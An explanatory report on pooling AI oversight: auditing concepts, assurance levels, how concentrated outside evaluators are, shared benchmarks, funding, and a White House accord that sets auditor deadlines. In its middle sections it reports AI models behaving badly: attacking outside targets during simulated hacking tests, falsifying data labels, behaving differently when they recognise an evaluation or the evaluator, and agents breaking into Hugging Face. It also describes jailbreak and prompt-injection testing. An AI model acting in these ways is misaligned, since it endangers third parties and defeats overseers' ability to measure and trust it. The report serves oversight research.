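# Centralized AI Auditing: Shared Oversight Bodies and the Risk of Concentration

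## What does it mean to pool AI oversight?

AI auditing is the examination of artificial intelligence systems, and of the companies that build them, by people outside those companies. Most of the current debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Few organizations have the skills or access to examine these developers, and many proposals would have developers share oversight, for example through one testing body for the whole industry or one authority that licenses auditors. Oversight is pooled when many developers or government agencies rely on the same examiner, the same body to approve examiners, the same tests, or the same source of audit funding. Pooling saves effort and can raise standards, but it also means that a single mistake or act of political pressure can affect every developer at once.

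Even within the United States, proposals vary widely. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, describes calls for many verification organizations, a single independent or semi-independent testing entity, a government body that approves AI systems before release, and outside examiners who work inside AI companies.

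### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation

A hypothetical developer, Calder, is about to release a new model. Calder claims that the model gives no useful help to someone trying to make a chemical weapon, and that a filter would block such requests anyway.

An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, a team runs an evaluation when it gives Calder's model several hundred chemistry problems and scores the answers. The score may be a poor measurement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

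An *audit* is an outside examination of whether a developer's systems, controls or claims meet stated criteria. Calder's auditor might run the same chemistry test, but would also check that the filter is switched on in the product customers use and that Calder followed its own release policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal for such work. It reserves the term "frontier AI auditing" for examinations with deep access to non-public information, and uses "evaluation" more broadly, for measuring companies as well as models. The criteria matter as much as the examiner. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology.

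*Certification* is a certifier's formal statement that a product or organization meets a standard. Calder might obtain a certificate for how it manages AI risk and show it to customers. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) quotes the definition from the international vocabulary: "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons."

*Accreditation* is approval of an auditor or certifier as competent and independent. The accreditor examines the certifier, not Calder's model. ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification* formally defines accreditation in terms of "competence, impartiality and consistent operation." A third organization can write the standard. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes standards that certifiers use worldwide but issues no certificates itself. Accreditation is optional under ISO's system. A certifier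 without it may still be reputable, but a customer has to find that out some other way.

### Four things that can be pooled

Suppose Calder has five rivals. All six companies could use the same examiner, or each could hire a different one, with a single body licensing the examiners and setting their standards. The examiners could also share tests and software, and one fund could pay for everything. These choices are separate, so a system can centralize some of these functions and not others.

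California lets multiple outside organizations audit AI, but the state decides which ones qualify. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, called it the first framework of its kind in the nation. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* explained before the signing that the bill sets up a state process to qualify and designate these auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. Calder could choose among several IVOs, but if the state qualified a careless one, competition among them would not correct that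 mistake.

Britain is moving toward a similar structure, with many assurance companies and one accreditor. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, though independent third-party firms make up a fairly small part of it. The national accreditation service, UKAS, is the only accreditor. But the roadmap found no AI assurance certification from a UKAS-accredited body, and the government judged the market too immature to rely on accreditation yet. UKAS has since been developing accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems. Outside AI too, certifiers usually get their accreditation from the national body of the country concerned, according to ISO's help pages. Above the national bodies, a single organization, Global Accreditation Cooperation, has taken over the roles of two earlier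 international bodies.

Separate auditors can share the same tests. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) meant to help government agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the first product of Scale's work with CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, which was called CAISI until autumn 2026. If six auditors all used DualChem to examine Calder and its rivals, their six reports would rely on the same measurement of chemistry risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has gone further with a whole evaluation platform. It will supply "exclusive data" for grading models in selected areas, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Keeping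 the questions private will make it harder for developers to train models to pass them, but also harder for outsiders to spot a bad question.

Payment is the easiest of the four to overlook. Brundage and colleagues describe most outside assessment as now funded by philanthropists and the developers, and the alternatives they list include insurers, a pool of money run by a regulator, and an industry-wide levy. A levy could support a dozen competing auditors, but they would all depend on whoever runs the fund.

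### Four ways a shared body can fail

*Concentration risk* is the danger that one body's failure affects everyone who relies on it. Financial regulators worry about this risk when many firms depend on a handful of outside AI suppliers. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) explains that the risk is hard for individual firms to manage because no single firm can see the shared dependency from its own position or remove it with its own controls. Calder and its rivals may each choose an auditor with great care and still never learn that all six auditors bought the same flawed chemistry test.

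That would be a *common-cause failure*, in which several checks fail for one shared reason. A *single point of failure* is a component whose failure alone disables the whole system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the second term to AI models, since a fault in a widely used model can spread to every application built on it. Even models that different companies developed separately may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. This finding is about the systems being audited, but it also applies to auditors who use AI to do part of the checking, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for material too sensitive to hand over directly.

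A shared body can fail its dependents in four ways.

The simplest is *error*, where the body gets something wrong. For example, its chemistry test misses a dangerous ability, so Calder and its rivals all pass. Bad measuring tools are not rare. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

*Capture* means that someone steers the body's decisions away from the public interest and toward the companies it oversees or a political patron. In November 2026, PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *AP sources* (2026), that officials at CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI is supposed to be an independent division of its department. Such a request is a channel for pressure,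 but it is far from proof that any test result changed.

In an *outage*, the body stops working or someone closes it. Outages can be partial. ABC News's version of the same wire story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described CAISSI as a tiny division with no permanent leader that has stopped publishing its research. Its staff may still be testing models, but an outside auditor who relied on its published work has lost that source.

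A *bottleneck* arises when the body works but cannot keep up with demand. Calder then either waits for its audit or releases the model without one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows something like the second outcome. Developers who sign it must undergo independent external evaluation, but, as Brundage and colleagues point out, only to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. A bottleneck can also lead to errors if the demand pushes auditors to rush their work.

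People tend to notice outages and bottlenecks because reports stop arriving. Error and capture can go unnoticed much longer because reports keep arriving and look the same.

### How far inside an auditor can see

An auditor's independence is of little use if the auditor can see only what any customer sees. Most outside evaluators had roughly that level of access at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues.

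Like ordinary public use, *black-box access* lets an auditor question Calder's model and read its answers without seeing its internal workings. Calder can make this access far more useful to an auditor by lifting limits on the number of queries and providing a version of the model without safeguards. If a model refuses every chemistry question, it may lack the knowledge to answer, or its safeguards may be blocking the answers. The auditor needs to know which, because safeguards can fail.

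*Gray-box access* adds a partial view of the model's inner workings through its written intermediate reasoning, samples of internal logs, or the raw scores it uses to compute the probability of each possible next piece of text. *White-box access* covers everything, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behavior), design and training data. The paper's glossary treats intermediate reasoning and raw scores as gray-box material, but its outline of the lowest assurance level groups them with black-box access.

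To learn about Calder as a company, an auditor needs other evidence: incident reports, board minutes, records of how Calder used its computing power, and interviews with the staff who made the decisions. Brundage and colleagues give several reasons why a correct finding about one model can still mislead. Calder may run an unreleased model internally, with wider permissions than the public one. It may change a filter the week after the audit ends. Or thieves may copy the weights from a badly guarded server and run the model without the public product's filters.

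### The four AI Assurance Levels

The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is. A high-level audit could establish very firmly that Calder's safeguards are bad. The cost figures are the authors' own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
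|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box, several model versions, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box, safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
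| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As AAL-3, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden projects | Entirely new methods of evasion |

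The lower two levels differ mainly in how much the auditor trusts Calder. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of what Calder states. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of Calder's own evaluations and confirms that the tested model is the one customers receive, but still assumes that Calder is not actively lying. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4, which still needed technical research, could both be reached in 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

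The levels also differ in how many organizations they need. One organization can carry out an AAL-1 audit. AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors, an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself, and payment from someone other than the audited company. It assumes that at least one auditor is honest and competent. The outline of AAL-4 includes checks by separate teams "with no shared dependencies," which would rule out the shared chemistry test. So the deepest audits in the proposal combine a central overseer with several examiners, and they require the most people.

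Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized nonprofits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred full-time staff on frontier AI safety evaluation. Money is also limited. Suppose the budget for auditing Calder and its five rivals is $6 million a year. That could buy two separate AAL-1 audits of every company at $500,000 each, one AAL-2 audit of every company at $1 million each, or AAL-3 oversight of one or two companies and nothing for the rest. Two AAL-1 auditors may catch each other's mistakes, but both rely on Calder to tell them which systems exist, so neither would find a hidden one. One AAL-2 auditor would see more, but no second auditor would be there to catch its mistakes. A shared test or a common accreditor would free some of the money, but oversight of all six companies would then depend on it. How many bodies should do which tasks, given limited experts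 and money?

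## How concentrated is AI auditing today?

When frontier developers release a new model, they usually publish a *system card* that describes how they tested the model and often names the outsiders who helped. These cards are the most useful public record of who tests whose models, and the same few names appear in them repeatedly.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists nine outside testers, divided by risk. SecureBio, a nonprofit research organization, tested the model's knowledge of dangerous biology. Irregular, a security company, tested its hacking ability. Gray Swan tested prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a file or web page hijack the model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Apollo Research both tested alignment, roughly whether the model stays within its limits and deals honestly with people. Four unnamed red-teaming firms looked for jailbreaks, prompts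 that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. The outside results on biology come from one organization, as do those on hacking, so there is no second outside tester to catch a mistake in either area.

Anthropic uses some of the same testers. It reported that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tested Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for the ability to automate AI research. METR tested Fable 5.1 for the same ability, according to Anthropic's card for that model. Both times, METR's findings agreed with Anthropic's own. Anthropic also reported that UK AISI tested Claude Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are mock computer networks for practice attacks. Irregular has worked on Anthropic's hacking tests too, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

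CAISSI, a government tester, has agreements with five developers, more than any of these other testers appears to have. On May 5, 2026, under its old name of CAISI, it signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* sets out the terms. Developers may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, staff from other agencies can take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can take place in classified settings. The aim is voluntary improvement, so each developer decides what to do about a bad result. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements from August 2024, which CAISSI has since renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with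 Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By May, CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

Outsiders also do work that is not a test of a new release. METR investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents, as Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, notes. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, studied whether frontier models behave differently depending on who they think is talking to them, a finding described by Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

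| Outside body | Developer or model | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Deception and sabotage | OpenAI |
| CAISSI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI (testing agreements) | National security risks | Digital Policy Alert; MeriTalk |
| Gray Swan | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Prompt injection | OpenAI |
| Irregular | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra); Anthropic (several models) | Hacking | OpenAI; The Next Web |
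| METR | Anthropic (Fable 5, Mythos 5, Fable 5.1) | Automated AI research | Anthropic; Anthropic |
| METR | OpenAI (Hugging Face break-in) | Incident investigation | Curi |
| SecureBio | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Biology: abilities and safeguards | OpenAI |
| Transluce | Frontier models in general | Behavior toward different users | Krywko |
| UK AISI | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Alignment | OpenAI |
| UK AISI | Anthropic (Opus 5) | Hacking | Anthropic |
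| Four unnamed firms | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Jailbreaks | OpenAI |

Most of the table's rows concern OpenAI or Anthropic, but models from Google, Meta and xAI may also have been tested, and newer models may have had other testers. The CAISSI row lists agreements, but not which models CAISSI tested or what it found. The table also doesn't show how thorough any examination was. Most of these engagements are evaluations, and few come close to an audit.

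### Why the usual index does not work here

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares. With each firm's share $s_i$ in percent,

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2$$

A monopoly has an index of 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms have an index of 4 × 25² = 2,500. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so four auditors with market shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% would have an index of 4,900 + 300 = 5,200. That market would be as concentrated as one with about 1.9 equal firms (10,000 / 5,200). Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

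Whether the index for the Astra card falls above or below the line depends on four testing firms that OpenAI has not named. Counting all nine testers, with one engagement each, gives each a share of 11.1% and an index of about 1,111, well below the line. But some of the unnamed firms could be companies that appear elsewhere in the card. Without those four, the remaining five testers have 20% each and the index is 2,000, above the line.

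Engagements also vary widely in size. Apollo tested Astra for three days, and for two of them it had high-volume access to a version whose reasoning it could read. Counting engagements gives those three days the same weight as a year of work. Revenue, the usual basis for market shares, would be no better, because METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, so its share of what they pay would be zero. Hours of expert work would be a better measure if developers published them for every tester.

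Even perfect data on hours would not settle what counts as one market. A team that specializes in prompt injection cannot replace a team of virologists. If only one outside body tests a model for biological risks, the concentration index for that risk is 10,000, however many firms test its jailbreak filters. If two bodies split alignment testing equally, the index for alignment is 5,000. A developer's customers would learn more from an index for each risk than from any total, but each index would still cover only the organizations that sign the reports, so six auditors of equal size would score 1,667 even if all six bought the same chemistry test.

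### The same tests and the same blind spots

Developers already share many of their tests. Anthropic reported five cybersecurity evaluations of its own for Claude Opus 5, and three of them (ExploitBench, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench) also appear in the Astra card. Both companies also have a biology test, AAV capsid packaging prediction, in which a model predicts whether altered versions of a virus's protein shell will assemble properly. Anthropic lists it in the card for one of its less capable models.

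Common tests make it possible to compare companies, but a mistake in a shared test can distort the results for all of them. ExploitBench gives a model known flaws in a JavaScript engine and asks it to turn them into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspects that the score is too high because the model had learned about old flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but remembered a different one and used it to break in. OpenAI built a private version with flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. An auditor who used only the public version could overrate every developer's model for the same reason. A shared test that missed a dangerous ability would be worse than one that overrated it.

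Shared testing software can also spread mistakes. UK AISI used an internal version of Inspect Petri to test Astra in simulated hacking contests, where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and other language models simulated the outside world. Inspect is UK AISI's open-source testing framework, which other evaluators also use, and Petri began as an Anthropic tool. When the rules did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. An explicit ban cut that to 2 of 500. But Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. UK AISI could not tell how much this affected its behavior.

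Apollo had the same problem with its own tests. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for an earlier OpenAI model. But across Apollo's tests, 41% of Astra's samples at one high setting and 51% at the maximum included reasoning that it was being evaluated. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence either way.

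So a government institute and a private evaluator, working separately, had the same reason to doubt their results. This is a common-cause failure, and a third auditor with a third simulation would probably have it too. The effects in Transluce's study were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI lab's employees. The study also suggests that the problem may be getting harder to see, because older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognized the person, while newer ones do not. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko.

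A shared supplier can cause trouble more directly. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the real systems of outside organizations, The Next Web reported. Anthropic said test systems had been left connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. This is Anthropic's account, and a misunderstanding would involve both companies. Irregular also tests OpenAI's models, though it reported running the Astra tests without public internet access. There is no sign that the same mistake affected OpenAI, but it could have, because both companies use Irregular.

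### Too few people, and too close?

The most heated argument about concentration is over who the evaluators are connected to. Curi reported that by September 2026, some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety evaluators too closely tied to the top AI companies. Critics also object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited money and time and has long treated AI as a major risk.

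METR has faced both complaints. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Christiano previously worked at OpenAI, founded the research group from which METR grew, and led safety work at the predecessor of CAISI, the government body that tests AI models. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR.

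METR replies that it takes no money from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials argue more broadly that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models.

METR's reply about the dates answers the charge that its investigator had a spouse on the board at the time, but not the concern that people who have worked together for years may not ask each other hard enough questions. The broader defense is right that auditors need relevant skills, since someone who has never worked on a large model may not know where to look. But anyone who makes that defense also accepts the critics' point that the field is small.

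The two complaints imply opposite biases, though, since friendship with a company might make an evaluator lenient, while ties to a movement worried about AI catastrophe might make it severe. The public results do not show whether either bias exists. METR agreed with Anthropic about automated research, but we would expect that from a captured evaluator as well as from an honest evaluator of an accurate company. UK AISI's finding that Astra attacked outside targets is harder to reconcile with leniency, and OpenAI published it.

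Some of the suggested alternatives would bring in new people. Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, though rival labs would bring an obvious conflict of interest along with their skill. A former Trump adviser suggested the programmer John Carmack. Another option is a consultancy such as Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor that already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations look only at performance and neglect, for example, how often a model creates security holes in the software it writes. His firm sells a competing service, but evaluators with similar training could well miss the same problems.

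Shared funding is harder to measure. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Substack essay, argues that independent AI safety work depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the philanthropic vehicle of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The investor Jaan Tallinn is another common source of funding. According to the essay, he led an early funding round for Anthropic and is the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

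The essay's sums are unreliable, because it gives the same $336 million both as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011. Not all of the essay's examples suggest favoritism. It reports that SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times and that METR has sought donors outside the usual circle, including the Pew Charitable Trusts. But concentration is a risk even if funders don't interfere. If several evaluators depend on one grantmaker and it changes its priorities, they may all have to cut staff in the same year. The essay notes that Coefficient Giving has published a post titled "AI safety and security need more funders."

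### Six companies need auditors by New Year's Eve

Demand for auditors is about to rise. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

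1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor.

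The third layer is closer to an audit than most of the work in the table because it covers how the company runs its controls.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for safety. If auditors adopt those standards, they will be auditing the companies against criteria the companies wrote, and any gap in the standards will affect the audits of all six.

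The pledges had no deadlines until December 3, when officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies and set some. Musk's SpaceX had by then replaced xAI on the list. Each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls must be in place by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

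An audit needs criteria, but the companies' deadline for putting minimum standards in place is a month after their deadline for hiring an auditor. An auditor who starts on January 1 may first have to help decide what it will later check, and would then be partly judging its own work.

The deadlines do not determine how many auditors there will be. Six companies could hire six different firms or all hire the same one. The existing evaluators have the most relevant experience, but they are few and already have other work. Amodei has also proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies to verify that a slowdown in AI development is real, which would take up more of the evaluators' time.

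Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. By that standard, six serious audits at once would require six teams, each with specialists in training, security, biology and many other fields. If the companies cannot find enough specialists, they can share a few experienced auditors or hire larger firms that are new to frontier AI. Sharing auditors would further concentrate the risk of error. Hiring new entrants would increase the number of auditing firms, but they might well rely on the same public benchmarks while they learned the work.

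## What can a central body do that scattered auditors cannot?

The shortage of specialists is an argument for pooling them. If only a few hundred people can examine frontier AI properly, they will probably get more done in one organization than in a dozen that each write their own tests and keep their files to themselves. The gain depends on which part of the work they share.

### Build the test once

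A good test can cost far more to build than to run. Suppose a chemistry test costs $900,000 to build and $100,000 to run on one model. If the auditors of Calder and its five rivals each build their own, the six audits cost $6 million. A single team that builds one test and runs it six times spends $1.5 million. With a building cost of $F$ and a running cost of $v$, the cost per audit over $n$ audits is

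$$\frac{F}{n} + v$$

which in this example falls from $1 million to $250,000. The difference matters most to small developers. Calder would hardly notice a $1 million audit, but a startup with revenue of $5 million would spend a fifth of it.

Pooling does not reduce the running cost, which can also be high. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive," according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A tester who gives a model too little computing power may underestimate how well it can hack.

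Auditors can also save money by sharing tests while remaining separate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that new auditing firms would find it much cheaper to enter the market if Inspect, UK AISI's free testing framework, became the industry standard. A central body that gives away its tools can therefore increase the number of auditors, though perhaps not the variety of their tests.

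### Keep the experts busy

Auditors can share software more easily than experts. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) asked 11 specialists what auditing one advanced model would require in the next few years if the risks turned out to be high. They estimated that automated benchmarks would need one to three people for a week, while red-teaming by experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would need 10 to 100 people for a month.

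At the low end of that range, if Calder and its rivals each release four models a year and each company has its own auditor, the auditors would need six teams of ten weapons experts. Each team would be idle for eight months of the year. A shared team could do the same 240 person-months of work with 20 people instead of 60.

This assumes the companies space out their releases, and they don't. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Auditing three models at once would take 30 experts, so with a team of 20, one model would have to wait. A pooled team needs some spare capacity, which reduces the saving.

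### Secrets, comparisons and lenient auditors

Governments also know things they will not tell a private auditor. To judge whether Calder's model could help someone make a chemical weapon, an examiner needs to know which steps usually defeat amateurs, and some of that knowledge is secret. UK AISI recruits partly from British intelligence agencies and works with national security agencies to identify threats, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Officials can brief one security-cleared team far more easily than a dozen firms. But Calder and the public may have to accept a finding without seeing the reasons for it.

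An examiner who tests every developer's models can also compare them. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An auditor who worked only for Calder could not have measured that gap. Six auditors who combined their results might have, but only if they had used the same tests and similar amounts of computing power.

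A single examiner also prevents Calder from choosing a lenient auditor. This is the usual answer to *auditor shopping*, in which a developer chooses the auditor or the report most favorable to it. But the single examiner may be lenient too, and then nobody gets a strict audit. Auditor shopping is a clearer argument for a common minimum standard than for a common examiner, since an accreditor could hold many auditors to the same minimum.

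A central body can also notice harms that separate overseers miss. Many British regulators deal with some harms from AI, but no single body coordinates them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that the gaps will leave some people without redress.

### Which audits need a public body?

These advantages are stronger for some audits than for others. Stein and colleagues compared nine existing regimes, nearly all American, in fields such as aviation, medical software and company accounts, to work out which audits call for a public body. They use "audit" broadly, to include evaluations. Each audit has three stages: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body assesses the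 auditors.

Four features of the work seemed to explain much of the difference. Together, the authors call them *criticality*:

- *Risk uncertainty* is high when people understand a danger poorly and lack agreed ways to measure it.
- *Potential for externalities* is the harm that a failure could do to people outside the company and its customers.
- *Verification cost* rises with the intrusiveness of the checks needed to confirm a company's claims. A trial under real conditions costs more than a simulation.
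- *Information sensitivity* is the damage that could follow if material from the audit leaked.

The more critical the audit, the stronger the case for a public auditor or one the government appoints. The next consideration is efficiency, since a public body can examine a handful of companies itself but would struggle to test every new radio device. The last step is to pick the auditor whose independence, staff, skills and access fit the job.

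By this reasoning, public bodies would take a direct part in gray-box and white-box tests of AI for critical risks. Private firms, under public oversight, would handle governance audits, most security audits and standard black-box benchmarks. For example, a government team would test whether Calder's model, with its safeguards off, could help someone make a weapon, while a private auditor would check whether Calder had followed its own release policy.

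The study describes how governments have divided the work but does not assess how well that division turned out. It also leaves open where AI belongs. The study scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on criticality and a few other factors, such as market concentration and how specialized the auditors' skills must be. Cybersecurity at nuclear plants averaged 2.66 and accounting 1.43. Advanced AI could fall anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on how the risks and the industry develop. So people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can accept the framework and still disagree about who should audit AI.

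### How many public auditors?

To estimate the staff a public body would need, Stein and colleagues counted the government employees who audit other industries. They divided each count by the industry's revenue and scaled the result to $25 billion, the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024. For example, aviation had about 1,800 such employees for a market of $63 billion. That is 29 per billion dollars, or roughly 720 for an industry the size of generative AI.

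| US audit regime | Public audit staff | Scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants (cybersecurity) | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power grid (cybersecurity) | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 |

They concluded that a US-sized jurisdiction would need hundreds of public auditors if AI proved highly critical. They call this a first, rough estimate, and some of the figures are less reliable than the table suggests. The accounting row includes only two officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission, who handle appointments to the audit regulator's board and approve its budget. It omits the regulator's own staff. Revenue is also a poor guide to the number of audits, as they acknowledge. If the AI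 industry's revenue grew to $100 billion, the aviation ratio would imply 2,900 staff, even if the same six companies still built all the frontier models.

Since 2024, governments have taken some of the paper's advice. Ten other countries have set up institutes like Britain's, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and several national institutes now use Inspect, much as Stein and colleagues hoped. The White House accord assigns audits of company controls to outside auditors, as the framework would. But CAISSI, the testing center of the country whose industry the paper's estimate was based on, is still tiny. Britain has come closer to the recommended staffing, though it has not followed the advice to guarantee access to the models by law.

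### Three years of the UK AI Security Institute

Britain set up the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023 as part of its science and technology department. The institute lists a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it had evaluated more than 30 models by December 2025, which is a little over one a month.

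The Star reported in May 2026 that the institute's staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, and had induced AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release.

It is harder to show what developers did about the AI Security Institute's findings. When the institute published its first trends report, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that the institute works with companies to strengthen their safeguards. Those safeguards have become stronger. Computer Weekly reported that, over several generations of models, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several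 hours. The testers still broke every system. Developers have their own testers and reasons to improve, so the institute can claim only part of the credit. The trend also doesn't show which repairs followed from the institute's findings.

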